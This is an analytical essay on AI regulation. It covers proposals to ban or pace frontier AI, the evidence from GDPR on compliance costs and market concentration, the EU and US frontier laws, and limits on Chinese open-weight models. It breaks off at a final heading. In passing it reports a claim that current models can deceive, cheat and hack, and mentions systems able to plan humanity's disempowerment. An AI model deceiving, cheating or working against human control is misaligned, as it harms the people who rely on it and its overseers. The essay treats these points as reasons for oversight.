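The bill's definition of superintelligence could cause trouble. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, includes any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes any system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching human performance is a much lower bar than the word "superintelligence" usually suggests. On the day of the announcement,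 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, roughly meaning AI as capable as a person. If he was right, the bill might outlaw a model that OpenAI was already releasing.

The sponsors' summary lists no side effects, but parts of the plan address possible ones. The bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to keep other countries from overtaking it. It would also have a public agency, advised by independent experts, decide when to resume, because Sanders does not want a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs" to determine the future.

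But the pause has no end date. It lasts until the agency is running and has written its rules, so a president could prolong it by failing to appoint anyone, or Congress by refusing to fund the agency. Barnett worried about this kind of open-ended restriction. Congress could reduce the risk by adding an expiry date.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants other countries to join a halt from the start. Scher, Abecassis and two other MIRI researchers have drafted an international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. They concede that the parties would not trust one another, so they make verification a key part of the agreement.

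The limits on research would reduce the overhang, because algorithms would improve less during the halt. But enforcing them might require the surveillance of scientists, another side effect that Barnett feared, because inspectors can find a large data centre much more easily than a few people with a new idea. MIRI's halt would also last until AI development could proceed without the risk of catastrophe, and Barnett thinks a condition of this kind could easily make a pause indefinite.

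Advocates of a halt mostly answer the objection that it would delay AI's benefits by proposing to leave existing models alone. Rodriguez points out that people could keep using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as they do today, and that businesses and scientists have barely begun to find uses for them. Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, also wants to restrict development rather than deployment, and to do so worldwide. This kind of halt would sacrifice much less than switching AI off. How much less depends on how many of the hoped-for benefits, such as cures for major diseases, need models that nobody has built yet.

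Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States should resume, but as slowly as it could without losing. This plan allows for Belrose's point that a lone pause can't last. It also gives China a choice between a deal and a race, though a Chinese government that expected to win the race might keep talking while American research was paused.

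### Pacing

Other supporters of regulation want to slow AI down without stopping it. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to back an international project to build the technical and political tools for controlling how fast companies automate AI research. Mowshowitz reports 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and the number later passed 1,300.

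The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Critics of a partial pause cite the same pressure as a reason not to try, but the signatories see it as a reason to build the means for everyone to slow down together. Research into such tools has few side effects of its own, though the money would be wasted if the tools never worked or nobody needed them.

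In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan identify three claims behind the letter: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be seriously dangerous, and an option to slow down is a good response. They find evidence of rapid progress towards automation, but are less sure how much automation would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be.

Amodei's September essay goes further than the letter, because he wants companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities now. He thinks the pause others proposed in 2023 made little sense, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. He compares studying the safety of powerful AI on the models of that period to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models are good enough to deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study these problems directly. He believes that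 even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan has three parts, which companies and governments need not carry out strictly in order:

- Outside evaluators would work permanently inside each frontier company, with access like an employee's, and check whether it kept its safety commitments. Banks sometimes have government supervisors on the premises in the same way. Anthropic has promised to do this whatever its rivals do.
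- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of these agreements might break competition law, so they would need government support.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible and they can verify compliance.

Amodei accepts that restraint could let others take the lead. He therefore wants to combine pacing AI development with limits on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against model theft, and measures against copying American models by training on their answers (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

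For talks with China, he describes four levels of cooperation, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. The levels differ in how much a state could gain by cheating. Secretly breaking the ban on biological weapons would not put a state ahead in AI, but continuing to train models during a full pause might give it a decisive military lead. Governments could therefore agree to the most limited measures with little trust, but would need reliable verification before they accepted a pause. According to the article, one of the measures in between, a limit on how fast AI improves itself, may be impossible to verify, because a data centre that is training a new model looks the same from outside as one that is answering users' questions.

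The same article finds a tension between asking America to slow down and asking it to widen its lead over China. It applies the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a trailing state stops racing when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, and argues that restricting the state's supply of chips doesn't have this effect. On this view, Amodei should have written more about sharing evidence of accidents with Beijing and less about chips. But chip controls are also meant to preserve America's lead. If they do, American companies can slow down for longer before anyone overtakes them, even if China doesn't change its mind.

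Slowing American AI developers might also slow their Chinese competitors. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that Chinese developers learn from the answers of American models and could steal American algorithms. If American companies had less capable models and worse algorithms, there would be less to copy and steal. This weakens the claim that American restraint just hands China the lead, but only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on copying rather than on Chinese laboratories' own discoveries.

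Supporters of a halt doubt that Amodei's plan would gain enough time. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. To him, Amodei seems to believe that a domestic slowdown might be enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If one or two years of research would not make AI safe, pacing would have many of the drawbacks of a halt without its main benefit.

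Fist and Khan's group discusses side effects most explicitly. They aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, and they want any measure adopted now to meet five criteria. The table's right-hand column lists the side effect each criterion addresses.

| Criterion | Side effect |
|---|---|
| Target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm | Badly aimed restrictions |
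| Slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible | Delayed benefits |
| Cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger proves unlikely | Wasted compliance costs |
| Do not systematically disadvantage cautious laboratories and countries | A lead for those who ignore the rule |
| Do not create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse | Concentration of power |

If automated research became dangerous, some people who hold this view would want companies to move staff and computing power from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads existing AI faster. Customers would lose less than under a general slowdown. But someone would have to decide which research is risky, and the companies know far more about this than any official. That gap in knowledge is one of the conditions that make regulatory capture likely.

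Anthropic's framework of June 2026 would exempt most companies and, for now, set its threshold at 10^25 operations. Anthropic expects that threshold to go out of date as dangerous models come to need less computing power, so it proposes reviewing the criteria at least once a year and eventually basing them on what a model can do, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A threshold based on capability could match the danger more closely, but a developer might not know whether a model was above it until after training.

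### Rules too weak to restrain anyone

A third group of critics fears that governments will adopt rules that look strict and change nothing. Such a rule can be worse than no rule, because legislators can cite it as a reason not to pass a better one, and the public may take a company's signature on it as proof that the company's products are safe.

The White House Accord of September 2026 is the obvious example. A former official of CFIUS, the American committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, examines its wording in *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (Homeland Security Newswire). CFIUS may accept a company's promises only if they are effective, verifiable and enforceable. The accord states that its signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt certain controls and audits, and no one could prove that a company had broken such a promise.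 The word "will" appears only where the companies commit to meet regularly and set standards, so the accord's firmest promise gives six large companies a role in writing the rules for their industry.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes a similar argument about the level of risk that society should accept. Governments set such levels for nuclear systems during the Cold War but have not agreed on any for AI. According to the paper, AI companies and AI safety groups have set their own limits instead, which are too lax because they assume an arms race and focus on speculative dangers. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, also thinks that talk of human extinction is often remote from people's material lives. It describes the conflict over AI as one about power, and looks to workers' organisations and local campaigns against data centres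 as well as to new laws. Many supporters of a halt would reject the point about extinction, which they consider the main reason to regulate.

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, explain how weak rules can accumulate. They borrow the idea of "technical debt" from programming, where shortcuts taken to finish a product on time can make every later change harder, until the team has to stop and rebuild. Regulatory debt builds up in the same way when a government relies on laws written for other purposes and industries. They cite the June order against Anthropic, for which officials used export law, as one example.

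They apply the idea to a proposal for an industry regulator modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed it in the summer of 2026, and Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised it. But FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed over nearly a century, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. An AI version would have no such laws or supervisor unless Congress created them. Even with that support, the advocacy group Better Markets finds little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately.

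Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that shortcuts, and the debt they create, are sometimes reasonable, and that laws covering only a few frontier companies may be necessary today. For the longer term, they want Congress to create an expert agency that would require safety tests and transparency, encourage competition and protect personal data. The duty to encourage competition is an answer to the concentration view. But an agency with such broad responsibilities would also regulate many smaller companies, which can least afford compliance costs, and the industry would have strong reasons to try to capture it.

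Evidence that weak laws prevent strong ones is mixed. California began with a law that requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The state will soon also designate and oversee independent organisations that verify AI risks. Illinois will soon require independent audits. Anthropic supported transparency laws at first and now calls for compulsory testing by outsiders. In these cases, modest rules did not prevent later support for stricter ones, although the incidents of 2026 may have done more to change minds than the earlier laws did.

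## Do compliance costs reduce competition?

A law that costs every developer about the same should hurt small companies most. AI laws are too new to test this well, so the best evidence comes from a European privacy law that took effect in 2018. That evidence is a reason to worry about AI laws that cover companies of every size, but it applies much less to laws that cover only the largest developers.

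### Websites and their suppliers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what companies may do with personal data. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began to enforce it on 25 May 2018. It applies to any company, of any size and in any country, that handles the data of EU residents. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger.

In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, hosting, visitor statistics and social media buttons. When someone opens a web page, the browser also contacts these companies, so outsiders can see which ones a site uses. The researchers scanned 27,303 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018, through a connection that made them appear to be in France.

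The average site used 14.5 vendors just before enforcement and 12.4 a week later, a fall of 15%. Most of the fall came within a few days of the deadline. Sites tended to drop the smaller vendors. Among sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival and then dropped one, 98.9% kept Google.

The researchers measured concentration with an index that adds up the squares of all the market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and four companies with 25% each score 2,500. The index for all vendors rose 17%, from 146 to 171. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, the peer-reviewed version, reports the same increase. The market was still very fragmented by this measure, partly because the index combines vendors that do quite different jobs. The index for advertising vendors alone rose 25%, from 348 to 436.

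Google and Facebook account for the whole increase in concentration. Among the remaining vendors, concentration fell by 6%. Both companies lost customers, but their rivals lost more. The share of sites that used Facebook's tools, for example, dropped from 49.8% to 45.0%.

Most of this had disappeared by the end of 2018. The average site used as many vendors as before, and overall concentration was back to its old level, though advertising remained 6.3% more concentrated. The recovery is hard to interpret because vendor use had grown by about 6% in the year before enforcement, so without GDPR it might have ended 2018 higher. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have gone back to their old habits once they saw that nobody was being fined. A law with stricter enforcement might have had a more lasting effect.

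The study compares the same websites before and after the GDPR deadline, with only one scan beforehand. It has no comparison group, because GDPR also changed how websites outside Europe behaved. Johnson and colleagues therefore put most trust in the first week's figures, which other trends had little time to affect. They did not observe prices, so they can't say whether websites paid more.

They observed customers leaving small vendors, not small vendors closing because they couldn't afford lawyers. Website operators are liable for what their vendors do with visitors' data, and may prefer a large vendor because they trust its compliance or simply because its product is better. Small vendors can lose business this way even if their own compliance costs are low.

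### Apps

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found much larger effects. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but 600,000 left in the quarter when GDPR took effect. About a third of all apps left around that time. The number of new apps per quarter fell by 47%.

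The apps that left accounted for only about 3% of total usage, so most people would hardly have missed them. The fall in new apps matters more, because developers can't tell beforehand which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run, consumers would lose about a third of the value they get from apps. This estimate comes from a demand model in which the missing apps would have been as good, on average, as those that appeared.

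Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) think Google caused most of the disappearances. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet a newer technical standard, and it then removed many apps that developers had stopped updating. The number of apps in its store began to fall in late March 2018, almost two months before GDPR enforcement began, and more than 116,000 disappeared in a single day. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, had no similar drop.

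Janßen and colleagues judged that Google's policies came too early or too late to explain the timing, but they don't discuss this purge. They also looked for a comparison group and couldn't find one. In the year after GDPR took effect, 42% of apps from EU developers disappeared, compared with 38% to 50% in six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan. They take this to mean that the law affected developers everywhere, but a worldwide purge by Google would produce the same pattern.

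Some of their other evidence has the same weakness. Apps that asked for sensitive data were about twice as likely to disappear within a quarter as apps that didn't. One would expect this from a privacy law, but Google was also removing apps that collected such data without a privacy policy.

The evidence on new apps is better, because their number also fell by about half on Apple's store, and Google's policies can't explain that drop. Both declines began before the law was enforced, perhaps because developers anticipated it or because the app market was maturing anyway.

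The most direct evidence is a survey of 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of GDPR's requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had gone out of business, so it may understate the damage. It shows that GDPR stopped some products, though far fewer than the headline figures suggest.

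Fewer apps do not necessarily mean less competition between companies. Janßen and colleagues counted apps but didn't measure the market shares of the companies behind them, so their results can't show whether large developers gained at the expense of small ones.

### Investment in start-ups

Jia, Jin and Wagman studied venture capital, which is money invested in young companies in exchange for a share of them, and theirs is the only one of the three studies with a real comparison group. In data from January 2014 to April 2019, the monthly number of deals for EU start-ups fell by 26.1% relative to American ones after GDPR took effect, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The fall was about 30% for companies less than three years old and 31% for companies that depended more on data. A comparison with the rest of the world gave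 similar results, according to the paper's abstract, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*.

Comparing European start-ups with American ones can overstate or understate the harm from GDPR. In an invented example, European start-ups go from 100 deals a month to 80, while American ones go from 100 to 105. If European deals would otherwise have grown as American ones did, the law reduced them by 24%, from 105 to 80. But if investors moved the five extra American deals out of Europe because of the law, the true loss is only 20%, because the comparison counts those five twice. The comparison can also understate the harm if American start-ups lost investment because they, too, have to obey GDPR when they have European customers.

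Investors seem to have moved some money. In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that deals led by American investors for EU start-ups fell by about 21%. Deals by EU investors fell by about 13%, but this could have been chance. American investors also joined more deals as junior partners of European investors, who presumably understood the law better. In a later version of the paper, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) report that American investors also became less likely to lead a deal or invest alone.

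So GDPR seems to have made it harder for the youngest companies to raise money, which could leave large companies with fewer challengers years later. We can't tell from these studies whether that happened. The effect was already weaker in the second half of the first year, and even the newer paper's data end in 2019.

| | Websites' vendors | Apps | Venture deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with | The same sites before the deadline | Earlier quarters | American start-ups |
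| First effect | 15% fewer vendors, 17% more concentration | A third of apps gone, 47% fewer new ones | 26% fewer deals |
| Did it last? | Mostly gone by December 2018, except in advertising | New apps still scarce in 2020, cause uncertain | Partly, for up to a year; unknown after 2019 |
| Main weakness | One scan before the deadline | Google's purge | Money may have moved to the comparison group |

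A survey of this literature, *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation*, finds that most studies of GDPR, though not all, report harm to companies.

The law's benefits are much harder to measure. Johnson and colleagues count each dropped vendor as a loss for the vendor, but it also means one fewer company collecting visitors' data, which was the purpose of the law. The share of new apps that asked for sensitive data fell from about 50% to 44%, partly continuing an earlier trend. Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of consumers' losses leaves out privacy gains that users don't notice. Economists can use earlier trends to estimate how many start-ups are missing because they never found an investor, but it is much harder to estimate how many leaks of users' locations never happened.

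### What the EU AI Act costs

The cost estimates for the EU AI Act are forecasts, and people have often misquoted the best-known one. It comes from a 2021 study for the European Commission by Andrea Renda and colleagues, and it covers the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. They estimated that compliance would cost about €29,000 for a system that costs €170,000 to develop, or 17% of the development cost.

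The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the Act, used the study to claim that the law would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. Renda's team objected that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5% to 15% of the total, and only to companies that took none of the required precautions already. If 10% of AI spending goes to high-risk systems and no developer already takes any of the precautions, the cost is 1.7% of all AI spending. The Commission's own estimate for a high-risk system was lower than 17%. It expected €6,000 to €7,000 for compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 for checking it, which is 5% to 9% of the price of the same €170,000 system.

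For small companies, the greater threat is the cost of the quality management system that any company selling high-risk AI needs. This is a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. According to the study, setting one up from scratch would cost between €193,000 and €330,000, and running it would cost about €71,000 a year. A start-up whose only product cost €170,000 to develop would spend more on the procedures than on the product. A large manufacturer probably has such a system already, and can spread the cost over many products. The average cost across the economy could therefore be small even if the cost was too high for some start-ups to pay.

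The Act gives small companies simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines, but it doesn't exempt them from the duties for high-risk systems. The estimates are based on the Commission's first draft, which had no separate duties for general-purpose models, so they don't show what the law costs OpenAI or Google.

Nobody can yet compare the forecasts for high-risk systems with actual spending, because the EU has postponed the duties. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AI built into products that already need safety approval has until 2 August 2028, a year longer than before. The technical standards for compliance were late, and many governments had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the law. Without the standards, a small company would have had to pay lawyers to guess what regulators wanted,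 and they might have guessed wrong. Jia, Jin and Wagman give this kind of uncertainty as one explanation for the fall in investment after GDPR. If the standards turn out to be clear, the delay may reduce compliance costs as well as postpone them.

No study appears to have measured the AI Act's effect on the number of AI companies, on investment or on the products available in Europe. Companies have withheld AI products from Europeans, but the best-known cases involve other laws. In 2024 Apple held back several AI features because of the EU's competition rules for large platforms, and Meta withheld a model that could interpret images, mainly because of uncertainty about GDPR. Both are large companies that could easily have paid for compliance. These cases show that regulation can deprive customers of a product, at least for a time, but not that it drives out small competitors. If anything,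 small European rivals faced less competition while those products were unavailable.

### Who the American laws cover

The American laws on frontier models protect small developers much more thoroughly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers only developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish basic information about new models and report serious safety incidents. The heavier duties, such as publishing a detailed safety plan, apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Counting affiliates stops a large company from avoiding these duties by using a small subsidiary. A start-up that adapts another company's model isn't covered unless it uses more than 10^26 operations itself.

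The draft federal bill of June 2026 uses the same revenue threshold but requires more. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), large frontier developers would have to hire licensed independent auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Illinois's SB 315 also requires independent audits, which are likely to cost far more than publishing a plan. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who wrote the federal bill, also wrote the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan is now revising. Lau and colleagues report that her version would add audit and disclosure requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Those duties would fall mostly on the leading laboratories, which have gone furthest in automating their research.

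Testing both revenue and computing power protects small companies better than testing computing power alone. At the price Barnett used in 2023, 10^26 operations would have cost about $100 million. If that price halves every two and a half years, the same computation will cost about $25 million by 2028, which many start-ups could raise. A law with only a computing threshold would then apply in full to start-ups that trained models at this scale. If the law also had a revenue test, they would face only the lighter duties until their revenue passed $500 million, although inflation slowly lowers that threshold in real terms.

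Under the revenue test, a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no sales could train a model as dangerous as any competitor's and avoid the heavier duties. This exemption is good for competition, because such a laboratory might displace the leaders, but a law meant to prevent catastrophes arguably shouldn't allow it. A legislature could close the gap by also counting research spending, as Anthropic's framework does.

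The federal draft's penalties could weigh most heavily on companies just above the threshold. They can reach $1 million per violation per day, so a single violation that lasted 30 days could cost a developer with $500 million in revenue 6% of a year's revenue. For a developer with $50 billion, it would be 0.06%. GDPR's main penalty grows with the size of the company, but that has side effects too. Johnson and colleagues found that websites with only a few European visitors cut about twice as many vendors as websites with mostly European visitors, perhaps because they risked the same share of their worldwide revenue for much less European business.

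### Costs that reach exempt companies

A start-up that no law covers may still buy access to a model from a company that is covered. If that company passes on its compliance costs, the start-up pays part of them, though probably very little. If a law costs a developer $10 million a year and its annual revenue is $5 billion, it can recover the cost by raising prices by 0.2%. A start-up that spends $1 million a year on the model would then pay $2,000 more. Losing access to the model would hurt the start-up far more, and a law that delayed new models would make such companies wait for them.

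Customers may also demand safety documents from exempt suppliers, a serious possibility given the loss of small vendors after GDPR. But GDPR made websites liable for what their vendors did, and most customers of AI companies have no such liability. The American frontier laws put their duties on developers, so a bank breaks no rule by buying from a start-up that has never been audited. The effect is therefore likely to be much weaker than under GDPR, unless insurers or banking regulators begin to demand the documents.

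The prospect of outgrowing the exemption should rarely deter investors. Suppose a start-up has a 5% chance of ever reaching $500 million in revenue, and the law would then cost it 2% of that revenue. Its investors would bear that small cost only if they had already made a lot of money.

### How good a guide is GDPR?

GDPR applied to almost every business with a website or app, and it limited how they earned money as well as adding paperwork. Advertisers pay about half as much for an advertisement when they can't identify the viewer. A duty to publish a safety plan doesn't reduce what a developer earns from each customer. SB 53 and the federal draft differ from GDPR in whom they cover and what they require, so the damage to small companies after 2018 is weak evidence that these laws would hurt small companies too.

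The AI Act's high-risk duties resemble the GDPR more closely, because they apply to small companies and carry a large fixed cost. The GDPR studies therefore give reason to expect fewer young companies and less investment, at least for the first year. They don't support a forecast of lasting concentration, because the only one that measured concentration found that most of the increase disappeared within seven months.

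Better evidence would require records from before a rule takes effect. Johnson and colleagues had one scan from the last two days before the deadline. For the AI Act, researchers could start recording now what companies of different sizes spend on compliance, how many start-ups sell high-risk systems and how much they raise. The Omnibus also allows a useful comparison, because some systems come under the law eight months before others. If investment falls in December 2027 for hiring software but not for AI in products that have until August 2028, the law is a likely cause, provided investment in the two markets had followed similar trends before.

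The American laws will be harder to study because only about five companies are above the revenue line, too few for any statistical method to separate the effect of a law from everything else that happens to them. Researchers could still look for developers that stay just below $500 million in revenue or put off a training run that would exceed 10^26 operations. They could also ask small suppliers whether customers have begun to demand audits, and collect contracts that require them. The most useful figure would be what each covered company paid for its audits, if legislators required companies to publish it.

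## What limits on open-weight models achieve

Exempting small developers from a law does little for them if the law stops large developers from publishing the models that small companies build on. A standard for open release can therefore cause harm when developers follow it. If every developer obeys a strict standard, the most capable models stay with the companies that sell access to them, as Howard feared. A standard that requires or rewards openness may let a dangerous ability reach everyone who wants it, and no later law can recall it.

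Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its developer's safeguards. A regulator therefore has to judge an open-weight model by what other people might turn it into, but can judge a closed model mostly by how the developer runs it.

### California's SB 1047

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed it by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut the model down. They would also have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

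These duties extended to versions that other people had modified, unless the modification involved more than $10 million of retraining. The bill treated those versions as separate covered models. Suppose a company publishes a covered model, and a stranger spends $50,000 modifying it and uses the result to attack a power grid. Under the bill, the attack would have raised the question of whether the company had taken reasonable care to prevent it. The company could point only to what it did before release, whereas a closed developer could also point to its monitoring and the accounts it had shut down.

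Wiener softened the bill as it moved through the legislature. He replaced "reasonable assurance" with the less strict "reasonable care", and narrowed the duty to shut a model down after open-source developers objected. If that duty had covered copies on other people's machines, developers who published weights could not have complied. Critics said that even reasonable care would require developers to be confident that nobody could use their models to cause a catastrophe. Supporters replied that reasonable care did not require certainty, and that developers already owed such care under existing law.

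Even if the supporters were right about what a court would decide, the bill could still have kept models closed. A company's lawyers advise it years before any court rules, and a company that loses little by keeping its weights private has no reason to test the law. Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody knows how developers would have responded. His own objection was that the bill judged models by their size and ignored where people used them, and so might have missed smaller models that were just as dangerous.

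OpenAI also opposed the bill, although it sold access to closed models and might have gained if rivals had stopped publishing their models. This counts against the idea that closed developers wanted the bill in order to hurt open ones.

### Proposals to bar Chinese models

SB 1047 would have applied to any company that did business in California, wherever it was based. But a foreign laboratory that only posts model weights online may not be doing business there. By 2026 the best open-weight models came from China, and American officials began to discuss whether Americans should be allowed to use them.

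The Chinese company Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 prompted the White House to consider limits on Chinese open models. Kimi K3 matched the best American models in several areas, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training its own model on Fable's answers. According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New York Times reporting, officials considered sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese makers of open models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them. After an outcry from the technology industry, the administration dropped these ideas for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive.

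Officials had earlier considered less direct methods. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models* describes a possible executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted legal responsibility for any failure. Nobody knows how to prove that a model contains no hidden flaw, so few hosts could have honestly given that guarantee. The order might therefore have had the effect of a ban.

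A government can also discourage companies from using a model without banning it. According to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, a source told Axios that procurement rules, threats of sanctions and public pressure were having a slower but more durable effect. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, had predicted that a little regulatory risk would make banks and other regulated companies avoid Chinese models, but that too much would scare the large cloud providers and "drive startups to sketchier providers". Start-ups would then run the same models with worse security.

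At least one company, the coding platform Cursor, may already be responding. It told Congress that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. However, SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and has its own AI models, so Cursor had another reason to switch.

### The July letters

Two groups of companies wrote to the government that month to defend open-weight models. The first letter, of 22 July, came from the Little Tech Association, and the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies signed it. They called the loss of foreign models "a tax on intelligence", which American start-ups would pay and their foreign competitors would not. Exame's *'Imposto sobre IA'* (2026) lists some of the letter's principles:

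- American developers should be free to publish weights unless the government shows that publication itself creates a material risk and that narrower safeguards would not be enough.
- Federal agencies may set stricter requirements for models from adversary countries in government systems and critical infrastructure, but hosting or adapting public weights in the United States should not trigger these requirements by itself.
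- The government should concentrate on measures it can observe and enforce, because published weights cross borders at almost no cost.

The letter also cites a survey in which nearly half of the companies that answered ran most of their products on open-weight models. The association reported this figure itself, and nobody has checked it independently.

The second letter came two days later from Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations, and had more than 270 signatories within two weeks, according to the newsletter article *Cui Bono*. The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They argued that restrictions would push development abroad and leave capability with a few providers, and that openness lets researchers everywhere find weaknesses and build safeguards.

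Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He proposed tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The same test can affect open and closed models differently. The developer of a closed model can pass by blocking dangerous requests. A test that ignored users' ability to modify open models would be too easy on those models, and one that accounted for it might, as Howard warned, stop developers from releasing the most capable ones.

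### How much American companies depend on Chinese models

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on 20 November after a seven-month investigation. They examined three companies in detail.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day (IANS, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, 2026). DoorDash, the food delivery company, has spent at least $5,000 on computing and operating costs for each of 25 families of Chinese models it has deployed. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, built its main coding model on one from Moonshot, and the public learned of this only when an independent developer recognised it.

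The companies said they used Chinese models because the models are cheap and fast, perform nearly as well as the best closed ones, and can be adapted to a company's own data. Airbnb said closed models offered "limited flexibility". Airbnb and DoorDash have paid nothing to the Chinese developers, so spending records are a poor measure of how common such use is.

The widest measure comes from OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to many models. In August 2026, 60% of the text that its American customers sent or received went through open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to Uren's (2026) Lawfare commentary on the House report. The figure leaves out companies that run models on their own machines. It probably also overstates the share among ordinary businesses, since a company that is happy with one closed model has little need for a service that helps it switch.

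Estimates of the price difference vary widely. According to the House report, American models can cost up to 30 times as much as Chinese ones for the same amount of text. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds a much smaller difference near the top of the market, where the best open model costs 60% as much as the closed leader. Suppose a start-up spends $10,000 a month on an open model and a ban forces it to buy a closed one. On Mozilla's figure, it would pay about $17,000 a month, which many start-ups could afford. At 30 times the price, it would pay $300,000 and probably close. Most start-ups would look for something in between, such as a weaker American open model.

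Some companies could also stop using Chinese models more easily than others. DoorDash thought it would need six months to replace one model built into a larger system, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. The committee chairmen compare the situation to that of Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese telecoms companies whose equipment Congress later spent $5 billion to remove from American networks. The comparison is only partly apt, because a downloaded model keeps working even if its developer goes bankrupt or Beijing forbids further releases, as it has reportedly considered doing for the most advanced models. Airbnb would lose future versions of Qwen, and its current version would slowly fall behind newer models.

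The chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, but they don't ask for a general ban. They also want products to come with a list of the models they contain, and they propose a national programme to build American open-weight models, with public computing power and lawful access to closed American models for training. These measures would not restrict most start-ups. A company with one federal contract might still drop Chinese models everywhere, because running two systems costs more than running one.

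### What a ban on use would prevent

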